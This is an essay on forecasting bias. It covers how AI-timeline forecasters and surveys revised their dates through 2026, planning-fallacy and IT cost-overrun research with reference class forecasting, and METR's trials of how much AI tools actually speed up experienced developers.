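How fast a forecaster's date for human-level AI should move later depends on her beliefs. The officials who thought it equally likely to arrive at any time between 2028 and 2048 should move their median later by only six months for each year after 2028 that passes without it. But suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is either 1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. Her median starts about 17 years away. After ten years without human-level AI, the 1% figure looks much more plausible, and her median is about another 38 years away. To show that a forecaster was biased in moving her date later, a critic would have to show that it moved by more than her earlier distribution implied and that news since then did not justify the difference.

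### Sixty years of predictions

People have joked for decades that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked this against 95 dated predictions made since 1950 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Thirty-four predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date they were made. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest.

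One explanation for the cluster is that predicting AI in 20 years makes a researcher's work seem important without risking embarrassment until late in their career. But the predictions could also have been reasonable. If everyone since 1950 had put the yearly chance of AI at 3%, they would all have given even odds of its arriving within 23 years, and there would still have been a 15% chance that it had not arrived by 2012. This would justify the whole record, though, only if people had learned nothing about the rate from six decades of research.

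Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study is better known for its mistaken finding that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column used to identify experts recorded how each prediction was justified, and that several people appeared in both groups. Armstrong then redid the comparison with better groups. People working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. Half of the predictions in this last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups therefore differed, and the people working specifically on human-level AI were the most optimistic, though the samples were small.

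Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 11 would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over half a century. The law also implies that older people should expect AI much sooner, since they have less time left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a near-zero correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time in the same collection. The hope of being saved from death is therefore a poor explanation for early dates.

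### Four waves of the Expert Survey

The Expert Survey gives a more uniform record because Grace's team asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in much the same way each time. The last column below shows the constant yearly chance of HLMI arriving that would produce the same median.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 1.5% |
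| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 3.8% |

Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. If they had assumed a constant yearly chance of its arrival, the date would have slipped to 2067, so they had already become somewhat more optimistic. Over the next two survey waves, the date came forward by 18 years in only two years.

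Each wave of the survey used a new sample, so the changes between waves are not revisions by the same people. The largest drop came when the survey expanded from two venues to six. Grace's team could test whether the expansion caused the drop by comparing the 2022 answers with those of 2023 respondents from the original two venues. A change in where researchers come from could not explain much of the drop. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave earlier dates, but a rise of 20 percentage points in their share would have brought the combined date forward by only about two years.

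New evidence may be an obvious explanation for the revision, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the second and third waves. But specialists should have needed these products less than anybody. They had watched language models improve for years, and the forecasters in Steinhardt's experiment were underestimating benchmark scores as early as 2021. If researchers in 2022 had the evidence but did not revise their dates until everyone was talking about chatbots, they updated too slowly.

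Three successive shifts to earlier dates do not settle whether forecasters update too slowly. Slow updating could produce that pattern, but so could a run of unexpectedly good AI results, and AI did beat most forecasts over the 18 months that Todd reviewed. To distinguish these explanations, surveyors could ask respondents to predict the date that the next wave of the survey will give. If respondents correctly predicted that their colleagues would move to earlier dates, the colleagues were neglecting information that was already known. It would also help to survey the same people again after a few months with little AI news, since slow updaters would still be revising their dates.

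### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use AGI to mean roughly an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
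|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting revisions in 2022 and mid-2024 that the table leaves out. This pattern looks like underreaction to new evidence. He had started by discounting the views of people who work on AI, on the grounds that people who believe human-level AI is near are more likely to work in the field. In 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He moved his date later twice in the rest of 2025, after correcting his model and building a new one.

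Newspapers exaggerated one delay by comparing a forecaster's most likely year with a later median. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes superintelligence arriving in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by then, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* and others compared its median with the old most likely year and reported a long delay. Kokotajlo's own median had moved back by two to three years in nine months. The passage of time alone can't explain a change that large, and he attributed it to progress having been slower than in the scenario.

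The group's own scoring gave some support for this. The February 2026 figure of 65% of the predicted pace was an average over categories of prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but they rejected that more flattering method. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Forecasters who score their own predictions have an interest in the result, but this group's first score was low enough to justify later dates, and its scores then rose as data came in.

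Kokotajlo and Lifland were by then moving their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project reported that in April Kokotajlo revised his median for an automated coder (an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers) to mid-2028. In August he moved it to November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. With ranges this different, the same news could reasonably move their medians by very different amounts.

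The November revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In the scenario, AI did not speed up research by this much until five months later. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

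| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's model and keep only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

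The closeness of the dates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because much of the data behind them comes from one company. The model's dates became later when the group also required the simulated futures to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

The least certain step is treating the 1.7-fold speed-up as fact. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the speed-up had less than a 4% chance. To raise 4% to 50%, the evidence must be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a figure this high if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance if it was not. The evidence would then be only six times as likely, and 4% would rise to 20%. Someone who became nearly certain on this evidence would repeat the error of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who ignored how many engineers were in the group. The forecasters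 can reply that they had other evidence and that the result shows the old model was wrong, so 4% was the wrong starting point. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls, is uninformative in this case. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%, and for a single revision from 50% the two amounts are always equal. If he had moved to 80%, for example, both would be 0.09.

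### Other revisions in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed its forecasts much less, though it last answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment. The institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, so any differences are not due to a change in who answered.

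| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down, so the average shift was small even though participants disagreed a good deal about what the year's news meant. Superforecasters moved furthest and closed about half the gap with the experts. Following the experts was reasonable, since they had forecast AI better until then.

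The panel first gave dates for AGI in 2026, so there is no earlier date to compare. The median forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it does.

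Several well-known forecasters revised their dates in November. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics.

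Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who joined a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, kept to later dates. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up AI research and thereby produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI with roughly that ability before 2028.

### Herding, vivid news and sound updating

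So many revisions in two weeks could mean that strong evidence had arrived, or that forecasters were copying one another. The forecasters know one another, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, another prominent forecaster of early dates. Lifland attributes his mid-2024 revision at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo chose one of the numbers in his August forecast partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher.

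Deferring to well-informed people is sensible, but when everyone has read the same report, it leads them to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three friends each give an event a 20% chance, then all read a report that should double the odds, raising the chance to 33%. If each treats the other two friends' revisions as two more independent reports, the odds double twice more, and all three end up at 67%, with their agreement looking like confirmation. Patel's revision is some evidence against pure herding, since he relied mainly on mathematics, not METR.

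Vividness is another possible cause. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) mentions people who wrote that METR's results made them feel physically ill. He had largely endorsed those results himself before deciding that people were updating too quickly. He argues that Anthropic might have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, and that METR's evidence covers only AI research, not whether automating it leads quickly to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, accepts part of this distinction. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he revises strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards runaway progress afterwards.

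The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, though he worries that some went too far. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Forecasters who ignored Anthropic's estimate because it came from the company, then revised their dates sharply when METR produced a similar one, may have trusted METR more, but those who had never looked at Anthropic's estimate updated late.

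Both complaints could be right about different kinds of news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster who follows every model release would then revise their dates too much each week and still too little after a major finding. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge whether METR's assessment counts as strong evidence.

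Forecasters' responses to contrary evidence are a better test of bias. Mother Jones reports that less than two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply. A forecaster who thinks the leading companies are similar should have reversed part of November's revision. One who thinks Anthropic is ahead could reasonably have reversed less of it, but should have stated that view before seeing OpenAI's figures. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters revised their dates a lot after the alarming report and not at all after the reassuring one, vividness or herding would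 be the more likely explanation.

Researchers could test this by giving forecasters the two reports in random order and recording their probabilities after each. Sound forecasters should end with about the same probabilities whichever report they read first. To measure herding, researchers could collect private forecasts before any discussion and see how much people change them afterwards when their colleagues have no new information to share. Forecasters can also state in advance how they would respond to particular results. If Kokotajlo had written down in August what his median would be for a METR speed-up finding of 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times, anyone could have compared his November revision with the one he had planned.

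## Late and over-budget projects

AI companies forecast when they will release a model or open a data centre, and anyone can compare the plan with the result once the project ends. Someone who forecasts human-level AI, by contrast, can revise the date for decades without learning whether any of the dates was right. Psychologists have studied project forecasts mainly in research on the planning fallacy.

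### When students expect to finish

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were near the end of an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Their predictions for the case in which everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students submitted by their own worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

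Students made the same error on smaller tasks. The averages below are in days and cover only people who finished.

| Task | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Schoolwork they meant to finish within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project they meant to finish within two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
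| One-hour computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer on their theses usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Students also seem to have believed their predictions. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing their schoolwork by the date they gave, but only about half that percentage did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

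Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish a project. Plans for the project made up 71% of their thoughts, past experience 7% and possible problems 3%. Most could remember being late before, but they tended to blame a temporary cause.

The researchers tried to get students to use their own history when predicting when they would finish the computer exercise. Students typically recalled finishing such assignments about a day before the deadline. One group recalled this just before predicting and still finished a day later than predicted, on average. Another group also had to work out what finish date their history implied for this exercise and describe how they might end up finishing on that date. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days.

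The prompt removed the optimism but did not make the predictions more accurate. Prompted students' predictions were off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for students who received no prompt, because some were now too pessimistic. The students' history was also a poor guide. Half had a one-week deadline and half had a two-week deadline. Finishing a day early, as their history suggested, would have meant taking about nine days on average, but they took less than seven.

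Outsiders, by contrast, overestimated how long the students would take. Another 123 students, acting as observers, each read about one of the unprompted students, including the deadline and that student's own prediction, and guessed when the student would finish. The observers' guesses averaged 8.5 days, compared with the 5.5 days the students had predicted and the 6.8 days they took. The observers thought much more about what might go wrong, but their guesses were no more accurate than the students' own.

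### Delays, hours and very short tasks

A project can finish later than expected even if the work takes as long as planned. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) followed 125 people who completed a project of their own, such as painting a canvas or writing a work report. The participants expected to finish 3.3 days before the deadline but finished 2.2 days before it, even though they predicted 17.4 hours of work and reported 17.3. They had started later than planned, and other things had presumably got in the way.

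This distinction helps explain why reviewers of the research don't find the general optimism it is popularly known for. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a review of studies of how long people think work will take, found that predictions missed by 20% to 30% on average, but about as many were too high as too low. People often overestimated the time small tasks would take. Some overestimates are deliberate, as when waiters exaggerate the wait for a table because customers get angry if it is longer than promised. Predictions were too optimistic for software projects of at least 100 working hours, where the median overrun was about 20%.

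Part of this link between size and overrun may be a statistical artefact. Suppose a hundred equally good programmers do the same task and each predicts 100 hours. Some are unlucky and take 130 hours, while others are lucky and take 70. An analyst who sorts the tasks by actual hours will find that people underestimated the "large" ones and overestimated the "small" ones, although every task was the same. Sorting by predicted hours can also create a false pattern, because predictions vary by chance too. There is therefore good evidence that people finish their own projects later than they expect, but weaker evidence that they misjudge how much work is involved.

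### Costs of 4,677 IT projects

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, obtained estimated and actual costs from companies and American government agencies for 4,677 information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Projects cost 80% more than estimated on average, but the median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, and overruns and underruns were about equally common.

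The difference comes from a small number of projects with enormous overruns. In 495 projects, or 10.6% of the total, the final cost was more than double the estimate. The worst was a small job that was estimated at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

The sizes of these large overruns follow a power law. If *r* is the actual cost divided by the estimate, the fitted curve gives the chance of exceeding any *r* above 2 as

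*P*(cost ratio > *r*) = 10.6% × (*r*/2)^(−1.3)

Each doubling of *r* makes an overrun only about 2.5 times rarer. By this formula, 4.3% of projects cost more than four times their estimate and 1.3% more than ten times. The actual share above ten times was higher. If overruns followed a bell curve, ones this large would almost never happen.

The same curve shows that the average is a poor guide to a typical project. It implies that the 10.6% of projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimates on average, which contributes 0.92 to the overall ratio of 1.8. The remaining projects must then have cost about 0.99 times their estimates on average, slightly under budget. Adding 80% to every budget would give most projects far too much and those in the tail far too little.

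The average also depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. If 99 projects come in exactly on budget and one costs 280 times its estimate, the average overrun is 279%. Without that one project it is zero. With a tail this heavy the variance is undefined, so the measured spread tends to keep growing as analysts add projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculate that the expected worst overrun rises with the number of projects to the power of 0.77, so a company with ten times as many projects should expect its worst overrun to be nearly six times as large.

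Heavy tails also weaken the case for pooling risky projects. If a company runs 20 independent projects with these odds, there is an 89% chance that at least one will cost more than double its budget. One extreme overrun can exceed the savings on all the other projects.

Delays were less extreme than cost overruns. Among the 962 projects with recorded durations, delays became about five times rarer with each doubling of the ratio of actual to planned time. Cost records are therefore a poor guide to how late a project might be.

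Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen when a fault in one part of a system forces changes in others. They simulated projects with 300 components, half of them unconnected and two connected to many others. One random component went over budget and passed the same overrun to every component that depended on it. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a tail much like that of the real projects. This shows only that the mechanism could produce such a tail, and the match is weaker evidence because the researchers took the maximum overrun for a component from their real data.

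Only 29 of the 367 companies approached took part, and the records leave out cancelled projects. Both facts probably make the sample look better than IT projects in general. But the ratios give a $1,500 job the same weight as a $500 million one, so the projects with the worst ratios are not always the most expensive failures.

### Setting a budget from past projects

Reference class forecasting uses records like these to set a budget. The planner makes an ordinary inside estimate, then chooses a class of similar finished projects and divides each one's actual cost by its estimated cost. She decides what chance of an overrun her organisation can accept and finds the ratio that the same proportion of past projects exceeded. She multiplies her estimate by this ratio to get the budget.

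Suppose a hospital group estimates that a new records system will cost $10 million, and uses the 4,677 IT projects as its reference class.

| Accepted chance of an overrun | Multiply the estimate by | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | $10 million |
| 10.6% | 2.0 | $20 million |
| 5% | 3.6 | $36 million |
| 1% | 12.3 | $123 million |

The group could reasonably set aside $20 million, but not $123 million, for a system it expects to cost $10 million. It therefore needs some protection against the worst outcomes besides a larger reserve. It might install the system in one hospital first, or decide in advance the cost at which it will stop.

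The planner should depart from these ratios only if she has good evidence that her project differs from the class. She must also check that her estimate resembles the ones in the records, which were usually "most likely" costs with no more than 15% added for surprises. If her $10 million already includes a 50% reserve, multiplying it by one of these ratios would count the same risk twice.

Choosing a reference class takes judgement, and planners can manipulate the choice. Public projects in these records cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times, so a planner who wants approval can argue that her project belongs with the private ones. All of the projects ended by 2014, before programmers had AI to write code, so the ratios may not apply to a software project today.

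Since the early 2000s, the British government has told transport planners to raise their estimates in this way. The evidence that the method works is weaker than its reputation suggests. Wiese and colleagues cite two publications as showing that it reduced overruns on large construction projects, but Flyvbjerg, the method's best-known advocate, wrote one and co-wrote the other.

Fewer overruns would also be weak evidence of better forecasting. If a ministry adds 50% to every budget, fewer projects will exceed their budgets even if its planners know no more than before. Contractors may also spend the extra money because it is there. As the computer exercise showed, a correction can remove the bias from a set of predictions without making individual ones more accurate. A fair test would randomly assign projects to the old and new methods, then compare final costs and the size of the errors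 in both directions.

### Four explanations for an overrun

Psychologists favour optimism as the explanation. The thesis students predicted finishing dates that were too early even though they had no budget to win and no rival to beat, so optimism can cause delays without incentives. But it does not fit the IT records well. If most planners had been too optimistic about cost, the typical project should have gone over budget, and it did not. The planners' more serious error was to allow too little for disastrous overruns, which resembles overprecision more than an optimistic best guess. However, managers may have cut features to stay within budget, in which case the median overrun would understate the planners' optimism.

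Other people's expectations can lower an honest estimate too. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen told groups of software professionals that a client expected a job to take 800, 40 or 4 hours, and asked them to disregard the figure. Their median estimates were 300, 100 and 60 hours respectively, compared with 160 in a group that heard no figure. An AI team whose chief executive has announced a release date may likewise come to believe in it.

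Some planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. One transport planner told researchers that planners often know the real costs, but that high figures reduce the chance of national funding. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe how the county of Lillehammer estimated that the 1994 Winter Olympics would cost about €100 million. The Games cost close to €1 billion. The county stood to receive most of the benefits and pay little of the cost, and it added new items after it had applied.

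Having a motive to lie doesn't prove that planners lied, however, because people may come to believe what suits them. In one experiment, people who could earn money for speed in a paper-folding task predicted shorter times than others did, but took about as long. They could not earn anything by predicting a short time, so their predictions were probably sincere. To separate deceit from optimism, a funder would need the planners' private estimates, perhaps by paying them confidentially for accuracy. Optimists would repeat their public figure, so a higher private one would suggest deceit.

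Overruns can also arise when nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the best estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

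The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, because luck then has less influence on the choice. These figures are from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original table.

| Gap between the true values of neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
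| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The same thing happens when a client takes the lowest bid. Suppose a job would cost any contractor $10 million, and each contractor's bid is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1 million. With three bidders, the lowest bid averages $9.15 million. If the client pays the actual cost, the overrun is about 9%. With ten bidders, the lowest bid averages $8.46 million and the overrun is about 18%. The client might conclude that contractors are optimistic, even though their bids were right on average.

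The remedy is to adjust an unusually good estimate towards the average. If the true costs of such jobs averaged $10 million, and both the true costs and the estimation errors had a standard deviation of $1 million, error would on average explain half of the gap between an $8 million estimate and the $10 million average. The client should therefore expect to pay $9 million. A company that picks the most promising of 20 AI projects should discount that project's forecast return for the same reason.

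Real bids vary for reasons other than luck. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. Those that had taken part in a preparatory study, and so knew more about the work, bid about 70% higher on average. The lowest bidder may therefore be the one that understands the job least. But when seven companies bid for another project and then each completed it, the one that had predicted by far the least work, 18% of the median, turned out to be the most competent, finishing on time and with good quality.

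If selection causes overruns, they should grow with the number of bidders, and the average of all the bids, including the winning one, should be accurate. The other explanations do not produce this pattern. Clients could check for it by keeping every bid and comparing the average with the final cost, although the losing bidders might have done the job for a different amount.

The remaining explanation is that the project changed. In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, criticised Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport projects partly on this ground. Flyvbjerg had measured overruns against the budget when a government decided to build, often years before anybody signed a construction contract. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that much of the later increase came from changes in scope and design, and that overruns measured from the contract were much smaller.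 Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that the earlier budget was the right baseline because governments rely on it when deciding whether to build.

Suppose a government approves a railway at $1 billion, adds two stations for $300 million and signs a contract for $1.4 billion. The final cost is $1.5 billion. The overrun is 50% measured from the approval but 7% measured from the contract. Without the extra stations, the railway would have cost $1.2 billion, 20% more than the government approved. The 50% figure is right for judging whether the government knew what it was committing to, but only the 20% could reflect an error in estimating the cost of the original railway.

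Growth in scope cannot explain every overrun. Planners expected the Sydney Opera House to cost $7 million and open in 1963. Buehler and colleagues note that a scaled-down version opened in 1973, at a cost of $102 million. For IT projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the final business case, which excludes earlier changes in scope, but their ratios do not adjust for later changes.

Most large overruns probably have several of these causes, and the final cost alone doesn't show how much each one contributed. To find out, an AI company could record its engineers' private estimates, every competing proposal and the cost of each later change to the plan.

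### One project and a whole field

Most people who forecast AI timelines are not planning a project of their own, so this evidence does not by itself show that human-level AI will arrive later than they expect. A developer who predicts her next release thinks about the steps she will take, as the thesis students did. An outsider who predicts when any company will build human-level AI is more like the observers, who overestimated how long other people would take.

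Leaders of AI companies have often promised developments too early, while outside forecasters have often expected too little progress on benchmarks. Both errors can occur together because a field advances when any one team succeeds. Suppose ten laboratories each promise a breakthrough within two years, but each has only a 20% chance of achieving it by then. On average, eight of them would miss their deadlines. But if their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed, so an outsider who judged the field by the typical laboratory would be much too pessimistic.

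The advantage is smaller when the laboratories share an obstacle. Suppose a chip shortage has a 50% chance of stopping all ten, and otherwise each has an independent 40% chance of success. Each laboratory's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50%. The advantage is also smaller when laboratories copy one another's methods.

Adding people to a single project helps less than adding independent teams. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, teams of four needed up to 50% more total working time to build a Lego model than teams of two, because they had to coordinate. With a 50% increase, doubling the team would cut the time to completion by only a quarter. Separate laboratories avoid this extra work, though they may duplicate one another's efforts.

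Parallel work also speeds up some milestones more than others. Only one team has to succeed for a theorem to be proved, but the date of full automation of labour depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. If that occupation is surgery, adding more teams that work on software will not bring the date forward.

A developer forecasting her own project has more control over whether the forecast comes true than someone forecasting human-level AI. If a model is behind schedule, she can release a smaller one on the promised date, or drop a feature and call the project finished. Nobody can make human-level AI arrive sooner by loosening its definition without other people objecting. Multiplying the years until a forecast date for human-level AI by 1.8, the average cost ratio for IT projects, would apply a figure about single projects' budgets to the timing of a race between many competitors.

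## Predicted and actual gains from working with AI

The IT projects Flyvbjerg studied predate AI coding tools, and a manager planning a software project today must also predict how much time AI will save. In a randomised trial of the tools available in early 2025, METR tested how well people make that prediction.

### A trial of early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic, works on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

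Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported their own working times. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Economists and machine-learning researchers also forecast the result and were paid according to their accuracy.

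| | Effect of AI on working time | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning researchers | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but all four estimates are far outside the interval.

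The correlation between the developers' forecast and actual times was about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

The experts' error may have come from a poor reference class. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI cut the time for a programming task by 56% and 21%. Neither tested people on code they had maintained for years. In one, people wrote a very basic web server, and in the other, 96 Google engineers did a set task (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). The average reduction is 38.5%, almost exactly what the experts forecast. We don't know that the experts averaged these results, but anyone who took the outside view from published experiments would have made the same mistake.

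That familiarity probably contributed to the slowdown, because the developers already knew things about their code that the AI did not. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. Becker and colleagues warn that the same tools might have saved a lot of time on a small new project. The trial is a poor guide to the much stronger tools of late 2026.

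### Why the developers felt faster

Even after the trial, the developers thought AI had saved them time. Nate Rush, who helped run it, told IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") that the study could not explain why.

Poor feedback is one possible explanation. A developer does each task once, with or without AI, and never learns how long it would have taken the other way. The average participant completed about 15 tasks. If tasks often take half or twice as long as developers expect, then even if AI adds 19% to working time, nearly a third of developers would see a time saving across their own 15 tasks. A participant quoted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* learned that the estimate of their own speed-up ranged from −200% to 40%, which is too wide to show whether AI saved them time.

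But noisy feedback should mislead some developers in each direction, so it can't explain why their average belief was so favourable to AI. We also need to consider their starting expectation. They expected to save 24% and later believed they had saved 20%. With feedback as noisy as in the example, such a small revision would be reasonable for someone who had been 95% sure that AI would save between 2% and 41%. On this account, the developers updated sensibly but had been too sure beforehand.

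Another possibility is that they mistook enjoyment for speed. Quentin Anthony, one of the 16, compared using AI to pressing a button that might solve the whole problem at once, and said this was more fun than the gruelling alternative. Some participants also told Becker's team that working with AI took less effort. Distraction could also make the work seem faster than it was, if people forgot the minutes they had lost. The participant with the wide range had often lost time to social media while waiting for AI to answer, though less so during the trial.

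However, the economists and machine-learning researchers expected even larger savings without having done any of the tasks, so neither enjoyment nor distraction can explain their forecasts. A shared expectation that AI saves time, and feedback too weak to correct it, could explain both groups' errors.

A new trial could separate these explanations by showing some developers their average times with and without AI as they worked. If their beliefs then became accurate, poor feedback was the main problem. If they could recite the correct times but still felt that AI had made them faster, enjoyment would be the more likely explanation.

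### A follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but called them an unreliable signal.

| Group | Effect of AI on working time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
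| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks, chosen by coin toss, without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

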